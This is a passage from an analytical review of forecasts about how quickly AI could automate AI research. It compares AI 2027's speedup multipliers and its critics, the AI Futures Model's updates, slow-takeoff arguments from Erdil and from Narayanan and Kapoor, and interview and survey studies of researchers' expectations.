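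The other method starts from a survey of five current and former AI company employees. On average, they expected 30 fast copies of every colleague to make overall progress about 5 times as fast. Doubling this to get the effect on software alone, then multiplying by the same 2.5 for quality, gives a speedup of about 24 times.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised at how well the two methods agreed. The agreement is less reassuring because both methods use the factor of 2.5, which comes from halving the result of a survey of eight acquaintances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 5× estimate for a superhuman coder also still depends on the method they rejected for the SAR.

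The survey of eight also produced the next multiplier. The median answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the research taste of the best researcher rather than the median one. An SIAR is two such jumps above an SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so 25× becomes 250×. ASI adds a further factor of 8, reduced from a larger figure to allow for diminishing returns, which brings the multiplier to 2,000×.

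The human-only times depend on another guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that AI equal to a median researcher would arrive after about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and that people would need another 5 years to reach an SAR, which would raise cumulative effort 1.5-fold. Going from an SAR to an SIAR takes twice as many doublings of effort as that, so effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, from 15 years' worth to about 34, a difference of 19 years.

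These figures imply returns to software research (r) of about 4, since 0.6 doublings of effort produce a fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings. Forethought's median is 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their higher value by arguing that most estimates measure how much less compute new methods need to match old AI. New methods may also reach abilities that the old ones could never reach with any amount of compute, just as Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best programs. That objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how much higher r should be. If the guess had been 10 years instead of 5, r would be 2.3 and the next stage would need 60 years of human research. At the same multipliers, that stage would take 11 months instead of less than four.

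### Is a 2,000-fold speedup possible?

Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies a rule from computer engineering to the scenario. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that stays slow limits the speed of the whole. Research would go 2,000 times as fast only if no more than a two-thousandth of the original work stayed at human speed. Besides running experiments, AI companies clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest.

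Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected this objection. They answered that if AI picks much more valuable experiments, progress can more than double even if carrying them out takes as long as before. Newman replied that progress is not simply the value of the experiments multiplied by the speed of carrying them out, and that companies can't work around every bottleneck by choosing better experiments.

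In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that an SAR by definition does every part of the research 30 times as fast as people. Any limit therefore has to come from compute, rather than from work that stays at human speed. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted having misunderstood the milestone in the first post, but still had trouble believing the highest speedups.

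Greenblatt's definition makes the multiplier easier to defend by making the milestone harder to reach. If a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to be good at everything researchers do, the four years between the superhuman coder (SC) and SAR must be long enough for AI to learn the last of those skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the four-year estimate on their judgment that such obstacles take years, but not decades, to overcome.

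Newman also noted that the forecast is a chain of guesses, each depending on the one before, so confidence in the final date should be much lower than in any single guess.

### Curves that reach infinity

The scenario's starting point, a superhuman coder in March 2027, comes from a separate model. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) projects METR's time horizon forward, here the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected to the shape of the curve, the treatment of AI's help with research and the number of inputs the forecasters had set by hand.

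The model gave a large weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The result is the same whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. titotal also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. They fit about equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

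The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) defends the accelerating curve. It argues that AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. It also objects that the nanosecond example starts the curve from a much shorter horizon but keeps the first doubling time the same. The first doubling should take longer from there, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is.

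This is a good argument that the curve bends eventually, but a weaker one that it was already bending in 2025. Lifland's own intuition was that the effect would become substantial only at tasks lasting weeks or months.

titotal's most damaging finding was a bug, which showed up when titotal ran the model backwards. According to the code, progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI, while one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at 3–30%. The code interpolated the multiplier itself between 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 for a superhuman coder, which gives 3.1 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1.9. Fixing this alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months.

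The documentation for the AI Futures Project's preferred version of the model showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the code never used the fit. Each forecaster entered a date instead. The project replied that the forecasters had used the curve to inform their judgment, and agreed that the documentation should have made this clearer.

After corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own, Lifland's median in the time-horizon version moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. (Even before this, the authors' overall views were later than the story. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, although they considered 2027 the single most likely year.)

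The remaining disagreement is mostly about what such models are for. titotal thinks nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little empirical support. The project argues that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Both can be right, but a reader who saw only the graphs could easily have mistaken the project's judgments for measurements. The project has since added a disclaimer about this.

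### The model that replaced it

The AI Futures Model combines the two forecasts. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder.

The model combines the pooled coding labor of people and AI with experiment compute to calculate how much experimentation a company can do. It multiplies the result by research taste to get research effort, which improves software with diminishing returns. The gains in effective compute then improve AI's coding ability and research taste.

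The AI Futures Project describes three stages, though the same equations apply throughout. In the first, AI automates coding, reaching the AC milestone. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher and becomes an SAR. How long this takes depends on how good its taste is when coding is automated, how quickly taste improves, and how much a shortage of experiment compute holds back the faster coders. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and progress either leads to superintelligence within months or slows until the company gets more chips.

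With Lifland's median inputs, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the accelerating curve or September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model gave December 2031. The project breaks down the five-year difference from the earlier date as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |
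| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Other inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

The two-year item combines the interpolation problem with the lack of diminishing returns in the old model. In that model, AI that doubled the speed of research would have made software improve twice as fast forever. Neither correction needed new data, and the project says better modeling changed its views more than new evidence did. A five-year shift from rethinking the equations suggests that uncertainty about which model to use was larger than the uncertainty within the model.

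The new model also forecasts a slower takeoff. In the 2025 model, each doubling of the research speedup took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, whereas in the new model's median case, each doubling takes longer than the last if research taste is the only thing improving. But the new model includes growth in the supply of chips during takeoff, and it still gives a 38% chance of getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence within about a year, the old median.

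Lifland expected somewhat faster takeoffs than this model produces. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 43% chance of going from AC to ASI within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

### From task lengths to coding uplift

Forecasts moved earlier again within three months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had stayed on the faster trend seen in METR's data since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5.

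Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change moves the forecast about six months earlier. It also shows the method's main weakness, which is that nobody knows what horizon full coding automation requires, or whether any finite horizon is enough.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore made coding uplift its main anchor. Coding uplift has a more natural endpoint, and its growth is probably closer to exponential. The project also published a simple version with three inputs: today's uplift, the doubling time of (uplift − 1), and the uplift that corresponds to an AC. An uplift of 1 means AI provides no help, so subtracting 1 leaves only the part that AI adds.

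months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians are 2×, 5 months and 20×. AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that takes about 21 months, so an AC arrives around May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift at AC | Arrival of AC |
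|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 20× | May 2028 |
| 4× | 5 months | 20× | September 2027 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | 20× | May 2029 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 20× | November 2027 |
| 2× | 10 months | 20× | February 2030 |
| 2× | 5 months | 32× | September 2028 |

Lowering the starting uplift from 4× to 1.2× delays the AC by only 20 months. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4×, while METR's trial data suggested 1.04× to 1.2×, a range METR considers too low.

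The doubling time matters more and is harder to measure. In Anthropic's surveys, average uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. The part above 1× therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The project raised this estimate to about 3.5 months because the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer.

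Employees probably overestimate their uplift. The doubling time is still right if they overestimate by the same factor every time, but not if the overestimate grows with their enthusiasm for each new model. The surveys cover seven months, and the forecast extends their trend for three times as long.

The full model calculates the uplift at AC, with a median of 32×. The authors think this is slightly too high, since a company could also use AI less efficiently than it uses people. The model can start from the time horizon or from revenue instead of uplift, and each author decides how to weight the three.

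Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for an AC. Their agreement is some evidence for that date, but Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three. The project acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed.

### Reality at 70 to 90% of the story's pace

The AI Futures Project also compares *AI 2027* with what has actually happened. In its early 2026 update, it estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August its estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. The project estimates that at 75% of the scenario's pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, earlier than the uplift calculation suggests.

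The August figure leaves out some older predictions about benchmarks and compute, so the rise from 65% may not be a real acceleration. Research uplift lagged well behind most other measures, partly because the authors now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. The least accurate prediction was about public interest in AI, which has little bearing on how fast the technology improves.

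This is a good record for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction. But it covers only the period before AI fully automates coding. The multipliers from 5× to 2,000× apply only after that, so they remain untested.

The takeoff part of the model changed in August for theoretical reasons. It now simulates the leading company's training runs to account for retraining time, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

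Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, suspected that the model was missing other delays of this kind and adjusted its output by hand. In a quarter of simulations, Halstead set a six-month minimum for takeoff from AC to AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Halstead also capped many slow takeoffs at two, five or ten years, because the model still leaves out any speedup in making chips.

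## Which numbers do slow-takeoff forecasts assume?

People who expect gradual change publish far fewer numbers than the AI Futures Project does. None of the best-known slow forecasts gives a value for r or σ, so readers have to infer most of the values from what the forecasters write about bottlenecks and dates.

### Twenty years to automate remote work

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, gives the most numbers. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), Erdil's median forecast for AI that can do all remote work is about 20 years away, with a 30% chance that it arrives within 10. Erdil estimates that such AI would earn around $20 trillion a year, roughly what the world pays people for remote work. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially, but Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies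 after 2000.

Erdil also gives a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress becomes ten times as fast for at least a few months while the supply of chips no more than doubles, which is close to a software intelligence explosion. Erdil considers an explosion "about as likely as not" if the arguments against it fail. These two figures imply about a 20% chance that the arguments fail. They also suggest a central value of r near 1 if neither compute nor data is a bottleneck.

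How soon AI could take over research is a separate question. Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a researcher's job takes much more than reasoning. It also requires acting independently, working with images as well as text, and staying coherent over long projects. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will also be able to do most other jobs, which puts full automation of AI research not long before 2045.

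If a tenfold speedup requires full automation, and full automation has about a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, then Erdil's 10% implies roughly a one-in-three chance of an explosion once full automation arrives. Much of the difference between this forecast and *AI 2027* is therefore about when AI will be able to do the research. Erdil finds explosive economic growth quite plausible after AI has automated much of the economy, because chips and data would then grow along with research labor.

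The initial speedup is probably smaller in this view too, though Erdil gives no figure. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but in 2025 they were less than 10 times faster at the kind of work done by Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for writing reports from web searches. Erdil expects this speed advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on harder jobs, whereas *AI 2027* assumes a 30-fold advantage for its superhuman coder.

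Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more cautious. It extends current exponential trends to 2030 and treats substantial automation of research as one of the things that could break them, so its baseline includes no large speedup from AI.

### What "normal technology" implies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They reject fast takeoff, but most of their argument is about how long people and organizations take to adopt new technology. They say this argument would hold even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up", so their forecast is compatible with almost any value of r.

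Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor chose not to give probabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say the AI 2027 team pressed them to describe what the world would look like in 2027. They answered that it would look pretty much like 2025, and they don't think dated scenarios for later years are meaningful.

The original essay briefly discusses research itself. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the field replaces its central ideas any faster, because researchers concentrate on whatever is popular. This implies a low λ, and so a low r. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of tests of research agents, offers some support for this, reporting that teams of agents did worse than their best member.

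The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, accepts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that conformity could hold back AI research, as it could any other field. It also accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that automation will increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Its own model has no sudden jumps either, because growth can be faster than exponential and still be continuous.

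Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have changed their view on whether AI can improve itself. In their 2025 guide, they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In the July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan called it achievable in the lab and thought it might greatly improve AI's speed and efficiency. But the term can mean anything from automatic tuning to replacing the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI, and Narayanan expects creativity to lag far behind.

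Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and human institutions to set the pace of AI's effects. They give no parameter values. Someone could agree with both claims and still expect a fast takeoff inside an AI company.

### The hardest tasks to automate

Suppose AI takes over nine tenths of research and does it ten times as fast, while people do the other tenth at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 19, with 10 days of human work and 9 days of AI work, so research is 5.3 times as fast. If AI does its part a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days and research is 9.2 times as fast. However fast AI gets, the human work still takes 10 days, so research can't become more than 10 times as fast, as in Tadepalli's example.

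The human part has grown from a tenth of the project to more than nine tenths, although people are doing the same work as before. This also weakens the feedback loop. Once AI does its part ten times as fast, a further 1% increase in AI speed makes research only 0.47% faster.

This is Amdahl's law, which Steve Newman used against *AI 2027*. Kapoor and Narayanan also use it in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They write that if many hard bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup of some parts of research would speed up the whole only a little. The overall speedup depends on the share of the work AI can do. The 9.2-fold speedup above is larger than Forethought's median, but if AI could do only half the work, research would not quite double in speed. In the July talk, Narayanan put coding and debugging at perhaps a third of software engineering. Automating only those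 would make engineers at most 1.5 times as fast.

Nobody knows what share of AI research people must do. *AI's most important number has never been measured* (2026) points out that published estimates for knowledge work come from studies of how people spend their time now, not of the minimum they must do. That minimum is also partly a choice. Newman writes in *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, that Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario depends on people deciding to stay in the loop.

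Economists use a less rigid version, in which doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the tasks that improve slowly hold back growth. This elasticity is separate from σ, which measures substitution between labor and chips, so a lab could have plenty of chips and still be waiting for people. *GATE* uses a single constant for how well AI labor replaces human labor, although its developers expect the real relationship to be more complicated and change over time.

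The same arithmetic makes the later gains from automation much larger than the early ones. Suppose AI does its tasks instantly and takes over another 1% of research every month. Research takes 50 months to double in speed. Later, when the human share falls from 2% to 1%, research goes from 50 to 100 times its original speed in one month.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which Erdil co-wrote, similarly argues that if tasks across the whole economy are complements, the last ones to be automated are worth much more than the first. Automation would be slow only if some tasks needed vastly more computing power or data than others. Steady automation of AI research would therefore look slow for years and then suddenly very fast, unless it stalled on the last few tasks.

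In a reply under *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, Newman imagines that AI research consists of 200 activities and that AI is little or no help with 10 of them. If those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast. By Greenblatt's argument about speed, if AI did those activities only as well as people but 30 times as fast, the limit would rise to 3,000 times. Newman's argument is strongest for tasks that AI can't do at all, or that companies won't let it do.

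### Progress has needed chips and data as well as ideas

Like Josephson, Erdil argues that the most important software improvements tend to need a lot of experiment compute. Erdil expects progress would fizzle out if a company multiplied its researchers while its chips and data stayed about the same. This implies a σ below 1.

The replies about compute, such as smaller and better-chosen experiments, also apply here. Data raises a different problem. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Each version of the cars had to collect data on real roads, and safety limited how quickly companies could expand the trials.

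The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took a long time to develop because AI learns inefficiently from data, and research can improve that. This is a good reply for AI research, since most experiments need chips rather than roads or patients, and companies can test a new model on their own staff immediately. But it doesn't show how quickly AI would learn to use data better, which is another research problem AI would have to solve with the same scarce chips.

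Erdil concedes that the arguments against a software explosion are "not very strong", because nobody has established how complex a researcher's job is or how badly extra researchers need extra compute.

### Work that nobody can score

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI will keep getting better at running experiments, but people will still have to decide which questions are worth asking and when to give up on an approach. The parameter for research taste would then improve slowly, except on problems that a computer can score.

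Their main evidence is an experiment from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and extra credits for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

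The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken, but dropped these after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

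This is good evidence that mid-2026 agents lacked judgment, but a single test can't show how fast their judgment is improving. The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and had their own preferred approach to the question. The agents also had six days, while the original researchers had worked for months, but this difference matters less because both agents stopped hours early with more than half of their AI budget unspent. TasteVal did measure a trend and found rapid improvement, but only on problems that have a score.

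One could also reply that AI progress may not need much open-ended work. The loop in the Jones model requires only efficiency gains, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that efficiency is easy to check and that AI has been improving it quickly. But they doubt that these gains would lead to explosive progress, and Tadepalli's model, which requires capability gains as well, partly supports their view.

### Fast and slow values side by side

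| Quantity | Fast forecasts | Slow forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research (r) | 1.2 (Forethought, stated); about 4 (*AI 2027*, inferred) | Near 1 if compute and data are not bottlenecks (Erdil, inferred) |
| Substitution between labor and compute (σ) | 0.83 to 1 (Davidson, stated as ρ) | Below 1 (Erdil, inferred) |
| Growth in AI's research taste | 2.9 to 4 times per year of progress (AI Futures Project, stated) | Slow on open-ended work, no figure (Kapoor and colleagues, inferred) |
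| Initial speedup of software progress | 8× (Forethought, stated); 5× to 25× (*AI 2027*, stated) | 10% chance of reaching 10× by 2035 without many more chips (Erdil, stated) |
| Full automation of AI research | 2027 (*AI 2027*, stated) | Not long before 2045 (Erdil, inferred); gradual, with no date (Narayanan and Kapoor, stated) |

With a fixed number of chips and AI doing all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1. Allowing for scarce compute and for the work that people still do, the condition becomes

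r × c × h > 1

Here c is the percentage by which research output increases when research labor increases by 1% and the chips stay the same, and h is the percentage by which research labor increases when software becomes 1% more efficient. Both are normally at most 1, and h is exactly 1 when AI does all the research labor.

The slow forecasters don't give all these numbers, so the example below borrows some from earlier sections. The values of r come from the OpenAI calculation, with software efficiency growing tenfold a year (2.0) or threefold (0.96). The values of c come from Forethought's reduction of a quarter (0.75) and Ho and Whitfill's of two thirds (0.33). The slow value of h is 0.47, from the example in which people still do a tenth of the work.

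| Case | r | c | h | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fast values | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Only r slow | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Only c slow | 2.0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Only h slow | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| All slow values | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Any one of the slow values is enough to stop the acceleration. Going the other way is much harder. Starting from the last row, setting c or h to 1 would not be enough, and r would have to rise above 6 to do it alone. A fast forecaster has to be right about several things at once, unless r is very high. (At r = 4, the loop would survive either of the other two slow values, but not both.)

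Of the three, h is the most likely to change by itself, because AI keeps taking over more of the work. With the fast values of r and c, and AI doing its part ten times as fast as people did, the product rises above 1 once people's share of the original work falls below about 5%. That share has to keep falling as AI gets faster for the product to stay above 1. Someone who accepts the fast values of r and c, but thinks AI research will need people until 2045, is predicting a fast takeoff in 2045.

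## Which research tasks do AI researchers expect AI to take over?

Most AI researchers who have answered this question expect AI to take over coding and debugging first, and choosing research ideas last. They agree much less about how fast research would go after that. The interview studies are small (the largest had 25 participants), and some of the forecasts in them have already turned out to be wrong.

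### What researchers expected in 2024

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities how they spent their time and how much of their work they expected AI to do within five years. They described forming hypotheses and planning as vital but fairly quick. Coding and debugging took much longer, even for senior people.

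All eight participants expected engineering to account for most of the automation, but they disagreed about how much there would be. Two thought AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions by 2029, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and the other four were in between. One called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

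Owen also showed them sample tasks from tests then in development. In one, the AI had to replace a model's attention mechanism (the part that relates words to one another) with a version that needs less computation, retrain the model and measure the result. In another, it had to find a timing bug in code running on graphics chips. Six of the eight said that AI able to do such tasks would automate a substantial share of their working hours. One put the share at 60%. If AI did that work instantly and the rest took as long as before, this researcher would work 2.5 times as fast. Another thought such AI would save only hours or days in a project lasting months.

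Six of the eight also doubted that AI would soon be able to do this, and they were too pessimistic. By mid-2026, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were repairing crashed GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's taste test, an AI wrote all the code from descriptions of the experiments and ran it. That is close to what Owen's two optimists had expected by 2029.

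Some researchers who study AI agents still underestimated the agents' engineering ability in 2026. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators before running their experiment, and nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents fixed every fault except a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. The collaborators predicted the agents' judgment more accurately. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the agents did. The median respondent gave the papers only a 30% chance of earning even a weak acceptance.

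The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar mistake by a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that 33% was only five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. So the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest, but the 2030 forecast was still off by almost five years.

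### Sorting research into tasks

The 2024 interviews mostly distinguished between ideas and engineering. Epoch AI's 2026 taxonomy is much finer, because its developers split a task whenever they thought AI might take over its parts at very different times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the taxonomy's six phases and uses the taxonomy to classify the work of the company's own agents. Most of the interviews took place before the taxonomy existed, so the last column is only a rough fit.

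| Phase | What it covers | What researchers expect |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Among the last to go |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Original ideas go late |
| Build | Code and datasets | Code goes first |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware, serving models to users | Optimists expect it soon after coding |
| Analyze | Results of experiments, behavior of models, outside research | Disputed, because results are hard to check |
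| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Rarely discussed |

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it needs little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. The ratings are Epoch AI's judgments, and it compiled the task list from published work and brainstorming, so people inside the labs may well find gaps in the list.

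A count of automated tasks could also mislead if AI doesn't need to work the way people do. For example, AI systems doing research might never have to write memos summarizing their results if they can share them in some other way. Memo writing would then count as unautomated even though it no longer mattered.

### Ideas, and checking whether they worked

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies and nine were academics. The interviewers asked what automated AI research would look like, how it would compare with *AI 2027*, and whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

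Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first helps with coding, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. One researcher at a frontier company thought the later steps would be short, since a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at AI research.

Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. In Epoch AI's terms, they expected AI to take over Build before Decide and the creative part of Design. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize the important ideas in advance.

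Two participants thought AI would produce ideas easily and that the hard part would be rejecting the bad ones. One of Owen's interviewees had described a practical version of this problem. If an agent tries a new method and reports that it failed, the researcher cannot tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Someone has to check, and the time this takes could cancel much of the gain from faster coding.

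*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a small example in which twelve applied AI researchers, in three teams, had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI's help. They found AI useful for reviewing literature, refining ideas and carrying out plans they had already specified, but its output was hard to read, check and combine before the deadline. The 100-minute limit exaggerates this difficulty, but if people insist on checking everything, Analyze tasks could hold up the rest of the work well before AI's originality becomes a concern.

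Communicating results seems to get little attention because people assume it is easy. But both AI-written papers in the main experiment by Kirgis and colleagues broke the conference's page limit, and the expert graders found them hard to follow. One had no figures in its main text, while the human researchers' paper had 15. These problems would matter less in a lab where the readers were also AI.

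### What would hold up a fully automated lab

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) surveyed five current or former AI company employees about a situation in which AI has taken over every task. In March 2024, interviewers asked them to imagine 30 fast AI copies of each employee, with computing power still growing at the usual rate. Forethought's simulation and *AI 2027* both drew on this survey.

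Most of the five said the main constraint is the time experiments take to run. Waiting for an experiment isn't a task, so Epoch AI's taxonomy doesn't include it. Even if AI reached 5 on every item in the taxonomy, labs would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

| Researcher | Estimate | Average pace compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5×, rising to 3× |
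| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3× |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20× |
| 4 | 3 years in under 4 months; 10 in 3–4 years | 10×, falling to about 3× |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year; 10 in 1–2 years | 3×, rising to 5× or more |

The researchers also disagreed about whether progress would speed up or slow down after automation. Researcher 4's answers imply that the first three years' worth of progress would come at ten times today's pace and the next seven at about twice today's pace, as if the lab would quickly use up the easy improvements. Researcher 5's answers imply the opposite, with the next seven years' worth taking at most one more year. These answers don't translate into values of r, because the scenario includes more chips every year. They are also rough, since the low end of Researcher 5's range, taken literally, leaves no time for the last seven years of progress.

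Much of the spread comes from disagreement about how much computing power AI labor could save. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would make experimental work only 5% faster, while Researcher 3 thought it would make the work ten times as fast. Estimates for avoiding all bugs ranged from 5% faster to five times as fast. People who had worked at leading labs disagreed as widely as the economists do about how well labor can substitute for computing power.

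### Would an explosion follow?

Only two of the 25 researchers in the study by Field and colleagues clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 16 expressed doubt at some point about whether the improvements would compound. Of the 21 with a clear view on the path to automated research, 12 expected current scaling trends to be enough for AI to match human researchers. Many of the others thought it would take a breakthrough, for example in memory or creativity. Eleven of the 25 discussed computing power as a possible limit, and five discussed data.

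METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting, some of whom had done machine learning research, and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

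When participants were then asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median probability of the acceleration rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The experts thought the acceleration more likely than not only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Perhaps they saw a large gap between completing projects and replacing the people who choose them. But the sample was very small, and METR warns that some of its combined figures are fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

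### Lab staff and academics

In the 25 interviews, most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One professor, however, saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work.

Participants offered several explanations for the difference in views between lab staff and academics. Lab staff see progress before the public does, and have watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong. People who believe in the technology are also more likely to join a lab, and labs have investors to impress. Academics face pressures too, and one participant said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

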